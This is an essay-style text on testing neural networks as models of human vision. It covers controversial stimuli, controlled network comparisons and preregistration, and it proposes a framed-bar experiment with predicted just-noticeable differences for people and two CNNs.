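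When two models make similar predictions for ordinary images, researchers can look for images on which they disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a way to make such images. A program starts with random noise and gradually changes it until one model classifies it as, for example, a 3 and the other as a 7. At least one model must be wrong, and people's answers show which is closer to human vision, so researchers don't need to know the correct answer beforehand.

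*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied the idea to faces. It tested how well six networks, with the same VGG-16 design but different training, predicted how different two faces look to people. With randomly chosen pairs of faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. With pairs chosen because the networks' predictions differed, the best was clearly the network trained to infer the settings of the computer model that had generated each face. This result is evidence against the other five networks, but it doesn't show that the best one is a good model of human perception.

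To find out why one network is more like people than another, researchers need to compare networks that differ in only one respect. Athreya and Malladi attribute differences in how networks group colours and objects mainly to what the networks were trained to do. But networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, so the results can't separate the two causes. Researchers could separate them by training the same design on the same images for two different goals.

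Researchers should also publish their predictions before they collect human data. Otherwise they can try many networks, layers and measures, and report only the combination that fits best. This risk is more than theoretical, since the blog post on severe testing quotes a complaint that peer review encourages researchers to highlight similarities between networks and people.

### An experiment with framed bars

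In the 2018 study, framing two bars helped people compare them but didn't help the networks, which had little room to improve. Cleveland and McGill attributed the benefit for people to Weber's law, which predicts that the short gaps above the bars are easier to compare than the bars themselves. The following experiment would test that explanation.

Each trial shows two bars about 240 pixels long, one after the other, for 200 milliseconds each, which is too short for people to move their eyes. A dot marks where to look, either the top or the bottom of the bar, and an eye tracker confirms that people look there. They then choose the longer bar. The bars have either no frame or equal frames that leave a gap of about 24, 80 or 240 pixels above the bar.

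There are at least three possible sources of people's errors:

- Every line that a person isn't looking at has the same uncertainty about its position.
- A line's uncertainty grows with its distance from the point where the person is looking.
- Uncertainty grows with the length being judged, as in Weber's law, wherever the person looks.

The table shows the JND in pixels that each would produce, assuming that people need a difference of 12 pixels, or 5 percent, without a frame. A reader who can use both the bar and the gap would combine them and have a JND of 1/√(1/b² + 1/g²), where b and g are the JNDs from the bar alone and the gap alone.

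| Frame and gaze | Same uncertainty everywhere | Grows with distance from gaze | Grows with length judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame, looking at top or bottom | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gap of 240, looking at top | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Gap of 80, looking at top | 8.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gap of 24, looking at top | 8.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gap of 24, looking at bottom | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |

If people look at the bottom of the bar, they already know where it starts, and uncertainty about its top limits their accuracy. A frame then helps only if people judge the short gap directly as a length. Human eyes would be somewhat less precise than 1.2 pixels, but the predictions differ enough to allow for that.

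The experiment would include two CNNs with the same design, training bars and task, differing only in how a program disturbs their images. For one network, the program would shift every line away from the gaze point by a random amount, typically 13 pixels. For the other, the typical shift would be about 5 percent of the line's distance from that point. Both should then need a difference of about 12 pixels without a frame, which is large enough for frames to reduce it. The networks would be trained only to choose correctly, so their results would also show whether such training is enough for them to learn to use the gap.

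In a few extra trials, judging by bar length and judging by the gap would give opposite answers. People would look at the top of the bar, and the gap would be about 24 pixels. One bar would be 4 pixels longer than the other, but its frame would be 8 pixels taller, so its gap would be larger too. Most people would probably not notice such a small difference between the frames. A reader who ignored the frames would choose the longer bar about 59 percent of the time. An ideal reader with the same uncertainty everywhere would choose it 50 percent of the time, and an ideal reader whose uncertainty grew with distance from the gaze would choose it only about 1 percent of the time.

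Before testing anyone, the researchers would publish both trained networks, their predictions for every condition, and the rules for excluding people. Forty people making 100 judgments in each of the six main conditions should be enough, since the important predictions differ by a factor of two or more.

If frames helped equally at every gap, that would count against Cleveland and McGill's explanation. If frames helped most at short gaps, but only when people looked at the top of the bar, the limits of peripheral vision would be a likely cause. If they helped just as much at short gaps when people looked at the bottom, people would probably be judging the gap as a length. In that case, the network with distance-dependent shifts could have matched people in every main condition except the one where they looked at the bottom, and a study without that condition would have drawn the wrong explanation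 from the match.
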